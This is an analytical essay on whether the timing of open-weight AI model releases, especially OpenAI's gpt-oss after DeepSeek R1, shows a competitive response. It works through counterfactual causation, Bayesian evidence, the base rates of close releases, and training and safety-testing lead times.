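# Inferring competitive response from the timing of open-weight releases

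## What it means for one release to be a response to another

AI developers often publish models within weeks or months of one another, and commentators often call the later release a response to the earlier one. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a language model that reasons in writing before it answers. DeepSeek (2025) advertised it as "on par with OpenAI-o1", a reasoning model that OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, offered only through its own services. On 5 August 2025, 197 days later, OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. *Introducing gpt-oss* (OpenAI, 2025) describes them as the company's first open-weight language models since GPT-2, released in 2019. The timing is consistent with OpenAI responding to R1, but also with several explanations in which R1 played no part.

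An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The smaller gpt-oss model has 21 billion of them and runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. Someone who has the weights needs no account with the developer and can train the model further on other data (fine-tuning). An open-weight model is not necessarily open source, because a developer can publish the weights without the training data or code. A company can alter or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can recall published weights and that users can fine-tune away the built-in safeguards.

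Özcan and colleagues, writing six days before gpt-oss appeared, infer a "fast-paced catch-up dynamic" between closed and open models from the order of events. In their account, OpenAI and DeepSeek announced comparable systems in early 2025. A few months later OpenAI and another American developer, Anthropic, released better closed models, and shortly afterwards DeepSeek updated R1 and came close to them again. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3*, makes the inference about gpt-oss itself. The paper compares R1 with Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, and reports that American laboratories "responded in part" to R1 with open-weight models of their own, including gpt-oss. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, makes the broadest claim, that R1 "triggered a market-wide acceleration".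 Qi supports this with a fall in the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia, a remark that rival laboratories were scrambling, and a count by the research group Epoch AI of over 30 very large models from 12 developers by mid-2025. But the share price reflects investors' expectations of chip demand, and the count includes any models that developers would have trained anyway.

If one open-weight release prompts others, a developer that publishes its weights also affects what its rivals publish, and a developer that withholds them may keep other models closed too. If releases do not have this effect, one can judge each decision to publish by the effects of that model alone.

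### The counterfactual

A competitive response is an action that would not have happened, or would have happened at a different time or in a different form, without a rival's action. The trigger is the rival release that supposedly caused the response. Ordinary language doesn't always distinguish between following a rival's release and being caused by it. Gordon (2025), in the *Fortune* article *OpenAI's open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up*, writes that OpenAI's move "follows a flood of Chinese AI models", which is true of the timing whether or not those models caused the move.

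This definition follows a long tradition in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* gives David Lewis's version, in which an event *e* causally depends on an event *c* when *e* would occur if *c* occurred and would not occur if *c* did not. R1 and gpt-oss both exist, so the only open question is whether OpenAI would have published gpt-oss if R1 had never appeared. Nobody can observe a 2025 without R1, so all the evidence on this question is indirect.

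The question is also ambiguous, because "without R1" could mean either that DeepSeek never trained the model or that it trained the model and sold access but kept the weights private. In the second case, OpenAI would still have faced an able and very cheap competitor. By Taboga's figures, DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens (fragments of words) of R1's output, against $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. If OpenAI would have released gpt-oss in that case too, it was responding to DeepSeek's prices or abilities and not to its openness. Testing whether openness spreads from one developer to the next therefore requires comparing what happened with this second case, where only the openness differs.

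A different problem is that the simplest counterfactual analysis fails when there is a back-up cause, as Lewis (2004) concedes in *Causation as Influence*. Chinese open-weight releases between R1 and gpt-oss included Alibaba's Qwen3 (April), Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (July) and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 (28 July). Suppose that R1 did lead OpenAI to publish, but that Qwen3 would have had the same effect three months later if R1 had not been released. Without R1, gpt-oss would still have appeared, perhaps a little later, so the simple test would wrongly indicate that R1 was not the cause. Alternatively, the whole series may have influenced OpenAI even if no single release mattered much. Showing that OpenAI was responding to Chinese open-weight models in general takes less evidence than showing that it was responding to R1, and the first finding should not be presented as the second.

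### Whether, when and what

A rival's release can change whether a developer publishes weights, when it publishes them, and what it publishes (the model's size, ability, licence and price). The claims quoted above concern different changes. Taboga stresses the decision of American companies to enter the open-weight market in the first place. Qi's "acceleration" is a change in release dates, and it could occur even if every developer published only the models it had always meant to publish. The catch-up that Özcan and colleagues describe is mostly a change in the models' ability.

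A rival's release can affect one of these decisions without affecting the others. In one hypothetical case, OpenAI decides in 2024 to publish an open-weight model at the end of 2025, and R1 leads it only to move the date up to August. In another, the date is already fixed, and R1 leads OpenAI only to choose the permissive Apache 2.0 licence over a stricter one. (Licences do change at such moments. When DeepSeek launched R1, it announced a move to the MIT licence and allowed customers to train other models on R1's output.) Both hypothetical cases satisfy the definition of a competitive response, but most readers would picture something else on hearing that gpt-oss was OpenAI's answer to DeepSeek.

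The decisions also differ in how late a rival can still affect them. A developer can cut a price or bring forward a launch within days, but it cannot change the number of parameters in a trained model without training another. How much of a release can be a response therefore depends heavily on the lead time, which runs from the decision to make the release to the release itself and includes training, safety testing and packaging. Within days of Kimi K3's release, Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5, and some commentators speculated that American laboratories keep finished models in reserve to respond to rivals. Taboga observes that the sequence is consistent with this but that no public evidence confirms it. Even if the speculation is right, Kimi K3 would have affected only the release date of Opus 5, because Anthropic must have trained the model before it could hold it back.

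### Other explanations of the same sequence

Chance is the alternative explanation that commentators most often skip. When many developers publish many models, almost every release comes soon after another developer's. How short a gap must be to be notable depends on the base rate, meaning how often releases fall within a given interval of each other when neither influences the other.

A release that closely follows a rival's may also have been planned earlier. If OpenAI had already decided to publish weights before R1 came out on 20 January 2025, R1 could not have prompted that decision, but it could still have affected the release date and the choice of model.

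Releases can also coincide because of a common cause, a change that affects several developers at once. *Hypotheses, Laws, and Theories* (Van Evera, 1997), a chapter of a methods guide for political science students, gives the example of mittens and snow blowers, whose sales rise and fall together in the northern United States because winter drives both. For developers, the common cause could be a new government policy or a fall in the cost of training. Two companies that react to the same change will publish at about the same time, and the later release may look like a response to the earlier one.

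A developer makes an anticipatory release because it expects a rival to publish soon, so the response comes before the release it responds to. According to Van Evera, a basic prediction of any causal theory is that change in the cause comes before change in the effect. Anticipation fits this rule, since the expectation comes before the release it prompts. But expectations are mostly private, so the public record shows the effect before its supposed cause. Anticipatory releases are ordinary behaviour in Qi's model of a race between two firms, where each gains by publishing just ahead of the other. An observer who looks for responses only among later releases will miss all the anticipatory ones, and may name the wrong company as the responder.

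These explanations need not exclude one another. A 2019 addendum to Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, makes the general point that rival explanations can overlap or operate together, and OpenAI could easily have had a plan *and* hurried it along because of R1. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, suggest a way round the difficulty, which is to rewrite overlapping explanations as a set of exclusive ones. For gpt-oss the set might run as follows. Without R1, OpenAI would have published

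- no open-weight model in 2025;
- an open-weight model in 2025, but on a clearly different date;
- an open-weight model at about the same time, but a noticeably different one;
- much the same models at much the same time.

Only the last of these makes "response" false altogether, and only the first makes it true in the sense that headlines suggest.

### Weighing the evidence

Political scientists face the same problem whenever they ask why a government did something once. They call the method process tracing: one collects evidence from inside a single case and asks which explanation it fits best. Much of the recent work on it rests on Bayes' rule, which in its simplest form is

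posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds express how probable a claim looked before the new evidence, and the posterior odds express how probable it looks afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose an observer gives a 40 per cent chance, or odds of 2 to 3, to the claim that OpenAI would have published no weights in 2025 without R1. A lawsuit then reveals an internal message that names R1 as the reason for gpt-oss. The observer judges that such a message had a 20 per cent chance of surfacing if the claim is true and a 5 per cent chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 4, which raises the odds to 8 to 3 and the probability to 73 per cent. If the lawsuit reveals no such message, the probability falls only to 36 per cent. *Process Tracing with Bayes* (Bennett 2014) uses these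 numbers to illustrate an explanation in the abstract. It also calculates that someone who moves from 40 to 95 per cent must think the evidence more than 28 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Few people who are sure that gpt-oss was a response to R1 have evidence that strong, and the 197-day gap between the releases is certainly not that strong. If OpenAI was about as likely to publish in that window with or without R1, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the gap should barely change the probability.

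A short gap between two releases can even count against the claim that one was a response to the other. Bennett shows that evidence which fits an explanation lowers its probability when it fits a rival explanation better. An open-weight model that appears two days after a competitor's is in the right order for a response, but two days is too short to train and test a model, so the timing fits an earlier plan much better. Repetition also adds little evidence, so ten articles that copy one another's guess about OpenAI's motives are worth about as much as the first.

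The chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is false is usually the hardest part to estimate, because a claim can be false in many ways. Fairfield and Charman give the example of a suspect's glove found at the scene of a crime. The glove is good evidence against the suspect if the only other suspect is a stranger, but weak evidence if the other is a bitter former spouse who might have planted it. Similarly, signs that OpenAI was in a hurry in the summer of 2025 would be improbable if it was calmly following an old plan, but quite probable if it was trying to get ahead of some other company's release. They would therefore be evidence against the old plan, but not evidence that OpenAI was responding to R1. Fairfield and Charman also warn that the numbers used in these estimates are partly arbitrary. One of their remedies is to report the likelihood ratio and let readers supply their own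 prior odds.

Much of this reasoning doesn't require numbers. Van Evera classifies tests by how certain a prediction is if the explanation is true, and how unique it is to that explanation. A hoop test checks a prediction that is certain but not unique. A claim must pass it to survive, but passing does little to confirm the claim. For example, a murder suspect who was not in the state on the day of the murder is innocent, but many people other than the murderer were also in the state. A smoking-gun test checks a prediction that is unique but not certain. Passing it strongly confirms a claim, but failing it does little harm, since most murderers are not found holding the weapon. Many predictions are neither certain nor unique, and Van Evera calls them straws in the wind. OpenAI named no rival as a reason for gpt-oss in its announcement, but this is a straw in the wind because companies seldom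 credit their competitors in a product launch.

Bennett withdrew an earlier description of hoop tests as strictly necessary and smoking guns as sufficient, arguing that no evidence makes an explanation certain or impossible. Fairfield and Charman would drop the names and estimate likelihoods directly. They are right that the difference is one of degree, but the names are still useful for the two ends of the scale, and the hoop test quickly eliminates weak claims. For example, Taboga lists Google's Gemma models beside gpt-oss among the American releases that came after R1. But Google published the first Gemma models in February 2024, eleven months before R1, so R1 cannot explain why Google entered the open-weight market, although it may have affected later versions. For gpt-oss, the equivalent test is the date OpenAI decided to publish. A record of a firm commitment from 2024 would all but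 rule out the claim that R1 changed whether OpenAI published, though R1 could still have changed the date or the models.

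## How often releases fall close together by chance

Estimating the base rate of close releases requires a list of comparable releases, their dates, and a way to turn those dates into probabilities.

### From waiting times to probabilities

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) provide a suitable list of model releases in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, a paper on a different problem. To prevent p-hacking, in which researchers adjust the instructions they give a language model until it produces the result they hoped for, they propose that researchers register the whole procedure in advance and run it on the next model to come out, since nobody can tune a procedure to a model that does not exist yet. The drawback is the wait, which has a mean of 14.5 days and a median of 10.3 days for a researcher who registers on a random day between 7 August 2025 and 27 May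 2026.

These figures cover 20 general-purpose chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They exclude small versions and specialised models, such as those for code or images. None of the 20 is open-weight, so the figures describe how often these four American companies launch major closed models, and open-weight releases need a separate count.

The simplest way to get from a mean wait to a probability is to assume that releases arrive at random at a constant average rate. Such a process is memoryless, meaning that a release is no more likely tomorrow because the last one was long ago. If the mean wait is *m* days, the probability of at least one release within *d* days is

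1 − exp(−*d*/*m*).

If releases came at random, with a mean wait of 14.5 days, another would follow within 7 days 38 per cent of the time and within 30 days 87 per cent of the time. The actual shares were 38 and 84 per cent. These figures include companies following their own releases, as OpenAI did when it launched GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 two days apart. A rival's model came out within a week of 6 of the first 19 releases.

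The formula assumes a memoryless process, which is a reasonable approximation for the industry even though it would be a poor one for a single company. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) gives a more natural description of how one company plans its launches. In its model, each launch has a fixed cost, so a company lets improvements build up until the gain justifies that cost, and its releases come at regular intervals. But when several companies follow separate calendars without coordinating, their pooled release dates look much more random than any one company's.

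A memoryless process with a mean wait of 14.5 days has a median wait of 14.5 × ln 2, or 10.05 days, which is close to the observed 10.3. This agreement is suggestive, but it doesn't test whether companies ignore one another, because both medians come from the same 20 dates and the comparison covers only the ratio of median to mean. That ratio could easily be the same if some companies reacted to others.

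Comparing the mean wait with the average gap between releases is somewhat more informative. The 19 gaps between the 20 dates average 15.4 days. If the releases were evenly spaced, the mean wait from a random day would be half that, or 7.7 days. If they were bunched, a random day would usually fall in one of the long gaps, and the mean wait would be longer than under random timing. Scattering the 18 middle dates at random between the first and the last gives an expected mean wait of 14.65 days, with a standard deviation of about 2.9 days. The observed mean wait of 14.5 days is almost exactly the value expected by chance. With so few dates, though, anything from about 10 to 20 days would have been unremarkable, so this comparison could have revealed only strong bunching.

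### Counting open-weight releases

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) studies how bond prices move around 47 major releases, 23 of them open-weight. The open-weight releases run from Meta's first LLaMA model on 24 February 2023 to gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, an average of one every 40.6 days. At that rate, the chance of at least one open-weight release is 16 per cent in any given week and 52 per cent in any given 30 days.

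The count depends heavily on which releases qualify. Björkegren leaves out Moonshot AI, Z.ai, MiniMax and Tencent, describing their releases as more minor for English-speaking audiences. The list therefore lacks Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, and shows no open-weight release in the 99 days before gpt-oss. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) has a broader list of 288 open and closed models from January 2022 to June 2026, or one every 5.7 days. At the other extreme, Lambert writes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026) that an open-weight model causes a "clamor of discussion" every four to six months. The table applies the formula to all four sets, using five months as Lambert's interval.

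| Releases counted | Average interval | At least one within 7 days | Within 30 days | Within 197 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 288 models of all kinds, 2022–26 | 5.7 days | 71% | over 99% | over 99.9% |
| 20 major closed models, 2025–26 | 14.5 days | 38% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 23 major open-weight models, 2023–25 | 40.6 days | 16% | 52% | 99% |
| Open-weight models that cause a clamor | about 5 months | 5% | 18% | 73% |

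A constant release rate is a simplification. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* shows the pace of releases rising markedly from 2024, and Björkegren's list has 5 open-weight releases in 2023 and 13 in 2024. Someone who applies a long-run average to a busy period will underestimate the base rate and find too many short gaps surprising.

For short windows, the choice of date also matters. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recommends recording a model's announcement, its availability as a hosted service and the publication of its weights as separate events. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and opened hosted access on 16 July 2026, then published the weights eleven days later. A rival's move on 20 July came four days after the announcement but a week before the weights were published.

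### What 197 days can show

These refinements hardly matter for R1 and gpt-oss, because the 197-day gap between them is so long. The formula gives a 99 per cent chance that a period that long contains a major open-weight release. The longest gap in Björkegren's list is 144 days, so OpenAI could have published gpt-oss on any day from the end of February 2023 to August 2025, and some rival's open-weight release would have preceded it by less than 197 days.

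Suppose the evidence is that a rival published a major open-weight model in the 197 days before gpt-oss. This was certain if OpenAI was responding to such a model within that time, and 99 per cent likely if it was not. The likelihood ratio is about 1.01, which would raise an observer's probability that OpenAI was responding from 40 per cent to 40.2 per cent. Counting only the models that cause a clamor raises the ratio to about 1.4 at most. If the gaps between those models are always four to six months, rather than random with that average, a 197-day window always contains one and the ratio is exactly 1.

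Zhang and colleagues met the same difficulty when they measured how a rival's release affects an older model's revenue. They used weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. A model's share of revenue was about 23 per cent lower in the four weeks after a comparable rival release than in the four weeks before, but it also fell by about 21 per cent in the rare periods with no comparable release nearby. Rival releases came so often, more than one every two weeks for the leading models, that there were almost no months without one to use for comparison. Zhang and colleagues conclude that timing could not establish the cause of the decline, so they looked instead at which models gained the share that the older ones lost.

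### Choosing the trigger afterwards

The calculation so far counts any rival release, whereas commentators name R1 in particular. But they named it after seeing gpt-oss, when they had many releases to choose from. Besides Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, Björkegren's list has Google's Gemma 3 (10 March) and Meta's Llama 4 (5 April) between R1 and gpt-oss. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of rule-breaking across 44 model versions, includes three more from the same months: a new version of DeepSeek's V3 in March, an updated R1 in May and an updated Qwen3 in July. That makes eight candidates besides the original R1.

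Eight releases in 197 days is one every 25 days. At that rate, a developer that responds to nobody still has a 70 per cent chance of publishing within 30 days of some rival's release. A commentator could also make the response look quicker or slower by choosing a different release to measure from. GLM-4.5 came out eight days before gpt-oss, and Llama 4 would give a longer interval. R1's fame is a good reason to prefer it, since a developer is more likely to respond to a model that everyone is discussing. But in that case R1's prominence supports the claim, and the interval adds no evidence.

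An observer can also choose what counts as a response to a famous release. They can include a rival's new open-weight model, price cut, looser licence or early preview, and ignore the companies that did none of these. Anthropic and xAI were exposed to R1 just as OpenAI was, yet Björkegren's list shows no open-weight release from either by August 2025. Anyone who claims that R1 pushed its competitors towards openness has to account for these two companies as well.

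This is p-hacking in another setting, and the same remedy works. Thomas and colleagues advise researchers to define which future models will qualify so precisely that a third party could apply the rule to any new release. To study competitive responses, an observer would write down, the day after a famous release, which developers are expected to respond, what would count as a response, and by when, then report the failed predictions along with the successful ones. Someone who had predicted on 21 January 2025 that OpenAI would publish an open-weight language model within eight months would have had much better evidence than someone who noticed the sequence in August.

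### Does competition make releases cluster?

The base rates above assume that developers ignore one another. Qi's model of a release race assumes that they react to one another, and it predicts that this competition makes releases cluster. If the model is right, a memoryless process is the wrong comparison for release timing.

In the model, two firms start work at the same time and each chooses when to release. An AI model improves the longer its developer works on it, but at a slowing rate, and later profits are worth less than earlier ones. The first firm to release takes more than half the market, and if both release at once, they split it evenly. In Qi's worked example, the first firm's share is 70 per cent, quality after time *t* is 1 − exp(−*t*), and future profits are discounted at 10 per cent per unit of time, where the unit is arbitrary. A firm with no rival would release at time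 2.40, when its AI model has reached 91 per cent of the highest possible quality.

A rival changes this, because each firm can raise its share from 50 to 70 per cent by releasing just before the other. Each therefore wants to release a little earlier, until leading with a poor model is no better for a firm than letting the other lead. In the example, this point is reached at date 0.38, when quality is only 32 per cent of the maximum.

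In Qi's Proposition 2, both firms release at that date, and the prediction of clustering depends on this. But Lemma 1 of the same paper rules out an equilibrium in which both firms plan to release at the same early date, since either would do better by releasing a moment sooner. Waiting is also better than tying in the example. A firm that ties at 0.38 earns about 0.15, while one that lets its rival lead and releases at 2.40, the date Qi's formula gives for the follower, earns about 0.21. The model's releases are therefore far apart, at 0.38 and 2.40. The same happens in Qi's version with one faster firm, where the faster firm leads and the slower one follows at the date that suits it best.

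The only competitive response in the example is anticipatory. The first developer released at 0.38 instead of 2.40 because it expected competition. The follower released at 2.40, as a firm with no rival would have, so competition did not change its date.

Qi's real-world evidence is also weaker than it appears. Qi calls November 2025 the "most striking confirmation" and says four companies released frontier models within six days. But the listed dates run from 12 to 24 November, because Qi gives OpenAI's GPT-5.1 a twelve-day range. The other three models alone span a week, from Grok 4.1 on 17 November to Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November. The dates in Thomas and colleagues' set put the four launches within 11 days. If that set's middle dates are scattered at random over the same ten months, the expected number of runs of four releases this tight is about 0.5. One such run is therefore unsurprising,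 especially when someone has picked it out for being tight.

The paper's earlier examples of clustering are GPT-4 in March 2023, Google's Gemini in December 2023 and Claude 3 in March 2024, which are nine and three months apart. Qi also notes that 29 months passed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 but only four between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Those are all OpenAI models, so the comparison shows one company speeding up. A higher release rate shortens the gaps between releases even when they don't cluster.

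Some other figures point to bunching. Zhang and colleagues find that models in the top quarter for ability appear at a rate of 0.54 a week, but in only 24 per cent of weeks. If they arrived at random at a constant rate, 42 per cent of weeks would have at least one. However, bunching can occur without any response to a rival. A developer that launches three sizes of a model on the same day adds three models to the count, all in one week, and a release rate that rises over the years leaves more of the early weeks empty.

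Open-weight releases also cluster. *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, May 2026) describes a month in which all the leading open-weight developers released new models, including Gemma 4, DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1. At the 2023–25 rate of one every 41 days, that many releases in a month would be very unlikely. But more developers were publishing by 2026, and a common cause could also have led several of them to release at the same time, so the comparison is weak evidence that developers were responding to each other.

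Developers also have a reason to avoid each other's release dates, because attention is limited. In *Racing to Release*, Liu, Kang and Yang (2026) studied 66,935 derivative models, which people make by modifying a base model that someone else has published. The models were on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. For each one, they counted how many others built on the same base appeared in the same week, and compared this with the number of "likes" it received from users. After allowing for downloads of the model and its base, they found that models with twice as many competitors had about 4.5 per cent fewer likes.

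Later releases had fewer likes too, by about 3 per cent for each month after the base model came out. Developers therefore have reason both to avoid busy weeks and to release quickly. If these correlations are causal, a developer could wait about six weeks to avoid a week with twice the competition without losing likes overall. But they may not be causal, and most of the models studied are small adaptations, not base models from rival laboratories. Likes also measure popularity rather than quality. The study therefore shows only that spacing releases out is a plausible strategy for large developers. If they do follow it, close releases would be rarer than expected by chance, and those that did occur would need more explanation.

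### Tests that need more data

With enough releases, one could use a permutation test to check for responses without assuming a memoryless process. The test compares the real dates with many artificial versions of them. Björkegren uses one for bond prices, replacing the real release dates with random ones 5,000 times to see how often chance alone gives a price movement as large as the observed one.

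Shifting a developer's whole calendar is a better test for competitive responses than shuffling its dates one by one, because shifting keeps the usual spacing between the developer's own releases. Thomas and colleagues' set has six OpenAI models. One could move all six dates forward by the same random number of days, wrap any that run past the end of the period back to its beginning, leave other companies' dates alone, and count how many OpenAI launches come within seven days after a rival's. The average count over all possible shifts is about 1.6, and the real count is zero. This gives no support to the idea that OpenAI hurries out models in the week after a rival's launch, but with only six launches, a count of zero could easily be chance. The result is also sensitive to the choice of window. GPT-5.5 came out eight days after Claude Opus 4.7, so widening the window by a day would raise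 the count to one.

Shifting also has a weakness, because it breaks up shared seasonal patterns along with any responses. The longest gap in Thomas and colleagues' set falls in the winter break of 2025–26. If every company avoids the holidays, their real release dates will be closer together than the shifted ones even if none of them is watching the others. A careful test would use only small shifts or shifts of whole years, and whole-year shifts require a long series.

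A more ambitious method is to model how each release changes the chance of the next. A Hawkes process does this for events that set off further events, such as earthquakes and their aftershocks. In the standard form that Laub, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Hawkes Models And Their Applications*, set out, the expected rate of events at time *t* is

λ(*t*) = λ₀ + Σ α exp(−β(*t* − *t*ᵢ)),

where the sum runs over all earlier events, at times *t*ᵢ. The background rate λ₀ covers releases that would happen anyway. Each release then raises the rate by α at once, and the extra amount fades at a speed set by β. If α is 0.01 a day and β is 0.05 a day, a release adds one percentage point to the daily chance of another, and this effect halves every two weeks. The ratio α/β, here 0.2, is the average number of further releases that each one directly sets off. In this example, a fifth of all releases would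 be responses.

To tell who responds to whom, the model needs a separate α for each pair of developers. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026) fits such a model to AI patents in eight fields of technology, where patents in one field can raise the rate of patents in another. The model would need negative effects to represent developers that avoid each other's release dates. *Estimating Product Cannibalisation in Wholesale using Multivariate Hawkes Processes with Inhibition* (2022) allows for negative effects in a study of products that take sales from one another.

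Two of the standard assumptions would have to change for AI releases. A model with a constant background rate would count the general increase in releases since 2024 as responses, so the background rate must be allowed to rise. The standard form also makes the effect strongest immediately after a release, which may suit a price cut but not an AI model that takes months to prepare. Laub and colleagues describe versions with a varying background rate and a delayed effect. But each adds quantities to estimate, and there are already too many. Björkegren's 23 open-weight releases come from six developers, so there are 36 possible effects of one developer on another or on itself, before counting background rates or delays.

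The problem is much worse for OpenAI, because gpt-oss was its only open-weight language-model release between GPT-2 and August 2025. A Hawkes model would have to estimate both OpenAI's background rate and its reaction to rivals from that one event, which any mixture of the two could explain. Shifting the date of gpt-oss does not help either. Any date after February 2023 would still fall within 197 days of some rival's release, so the artificial dates look the same as the real one.

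The figure for R1 alone is more interesting but unreliable, because it depends on the start date chosen. About 2,100 days passed between the full release of GPT-2 in November 2019 and the release of gpt-oss, and the 197 days after R1 make up 9 per cent of that period. The share is 22 per cent if the period starts in February 2023, when Meta's LLaMA opened the modern series of open-weight releases, and close to 100 per cent if it starts in January 2025. The period should start when OpenAI first became at all likely to publish weights again, but that date cannot be inferred from a single release.

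## How long a release takes to prepare

A developer has to prepare a model before publishing it, so a rival's action can only have prompted a release if it came early enough to leave time for that preparation. Under this hoop test, if the work must have begun before the rival acted, the rival's action did not cause the project, though it may still have changed the release date or the licence.

GLM-4.5, for example, came out only eight days before gpt-oss, so it cannot be the reason OpenAI built gpt-oss. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. Finishing that in eight days would have required about 11,000 chips running without interruption and left no time to test the model.

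The test depends on the shortest time the developer could have needed to do the work. Average preparation times are a poor guide to that minimum, because a company responding to a rival has a reason to hurry. As with any hoop test, passing confirms little, because OpenAI had the same time to build gpt-oss after R1 whether or not it was responding to R1.

### The stages of preparation

Preparation starts with data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes the training of six open models, lists web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text, along with about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic data. Developers seldom publish how long it takes to collect and filter this data, but they can reuse much of it for later models. For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filters for hazardous biological, chemical and nuclear material. It also kept GPT-4o's tokenizer, the program that divides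 text into tokens, and added only the tokens needed for a new chat format.

Pretraining comes next and usually takes the most compute. The model gains most of its knowledge and language ability by learning to predict the next token across trillions of tokens. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives an unusually detailed timetable for a model with 32 billion parameters, trained on up to 1,024 H100s. Pretraining took about 47 of the roughly 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model.

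Post-training, which teaches a pretrained model to follow instructions, reason at length and use tools, took the other nine days. Olmo's developers ran each step several times to find the best settings. This stage is not always shorter for a smaller model. In *K2-Horizon*, post-training took 13.3 days for a model with 375 billion parameters and 14.1 days for one with 7 billion. OpenAI had a head start with gpt-oss because it used much the same post-training methods as for its closed models o3 and o4-mini, but it still had to run them on the new models.

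These training stages cannot overlap for a single model, because each one starts from the checkpoint (the saved version of the model) that the previous stage produced. But a developer can start from a checkpoint it already has. After releasing Olmo 3, its developers continued one post-training run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and released the result as Olmo 3.1. A developer with a suitable checkpoint could therefore respond to a rival with a better model in about a month, even if the original took much longer to build.

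Safety testing can overlap with training. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported outside evaluations of early checkpoints. It also began some of the safety work for gpt-oss on a different model. OpenAI planned to fine-tune gpt-oss for harmful uses, as an attacker might, and measure how dangerous the result was. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the plan in an early draft that reported results from o4-mini. OpenAI asked reviewers for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, then ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b in light of their advice. It could have developed the method while gpt-oss was still in training, with only the last experiments left to run once the model was ready.

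The last stage is packaging, which makes the model easy for others to run. Before the launch, OpenAI worked with at least 14 software and hosting platforms, including Hugging Face and Amazon's AWS, and with four chip companies to help the models run well on their hardware. It wrote reference programs for running the models, and Microsoft had a Windows version ready on the day of release. OpenAI has not published how long any of this took. Partners could have done much of it during the safety tests, because writing compatible software depends more on a model's architecture and file format than on its final weights.

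Because these stages overlap, adding up their lengths overestimates the minimum lead time. The minimum is the length of the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. For an entirely new model, that chain includes pretraining, post-training and any safety tests that require a nearly finished model. It includes data collection only if the developer doesn't already have suitable data.

### From GPU-hours to days

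Developers often report the computing used for training in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour. If all the chips run all the time, the length of the training in days is

days = GPU-hours ÷ (number of GPUs × 24).

Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours, which would be about 43 days on 2,048 GPUs or about 11 days on 8,192. The smaller gpt-oss model needed just over a tenth as many hours, so training it would have added a few days at most.

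OpenAI did not publish the number of GPUs, which is a common omission. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an index of what developers disclose about pretraining, gives no credit for hardware to those that name the type of chip but not the number. The index has a separate item for how long a model took to build, and disclosing that would make the calculation unnecessary. DeepSeek published both the GPU-hours and the number of GPUs for the model R1 was built on.

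The formula gives a minimum, because real training runs have interruptions. *Apertus* (2025) describes a Swiss model with 70 billion parameters whose main training run used about 6 million GPU-hours. On 4,096 GPUs, the formula gives 61 days. The developers estimate that the run would realistically take about 90 days, nearly 50 per cent longer, even with everything already set up. The same allowance would raise the estimates for gpt-oss-120b to 63 days on 2,048 GPUs and 16 days on 8,192. OpenAI has far more experience of large training runs, so its delays were probably smaller. But its figure of 2.1 million GPU-hours appears in a passage on pretraining and may leave out post-training.

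A company can also change the number of GPUs it uses. A developer in a hurry can move chips from other projects, which can save a lot of time even though a run becomes less efficient when spread over very many chips. An observer who assumes a small number of GPUs is therefore assuming that the developer did not hurry, which is part of what the test is meant to determine.

### How long safety testing takes

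OpenAI took about seven months to prepare GPT-4 for launch. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) dates the work on the model and its deployment plan from "early August" of 2022, and the model launched in March 2023. As part of this preparation, OpenAI used outside experts' findings to retrain the model and improve its monitoring.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety testing. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* gives the comparison as six months for GPT-4 and only days for o3, and Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) also describes a cut from months to days. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the testing periods that companies and evaluators have disclosed. Miclchen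 used an AI model for the research and checked some of the entries by hand. The published figures for o3 suggest a less drastic cut than the press reports do, with OpenAI's own document giving 15 days for o3 and o4-mini and METR giving three weeks.

| Model | Launch | Time that outside testers had before launch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 2.5 months (several groups of experts) |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 6 days (METR) |
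| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 7 days (METR) |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | 15 days or three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | two weeks (METR) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 8 days (UK AI Security Institute) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3 working days (UK AI Security Institute) |
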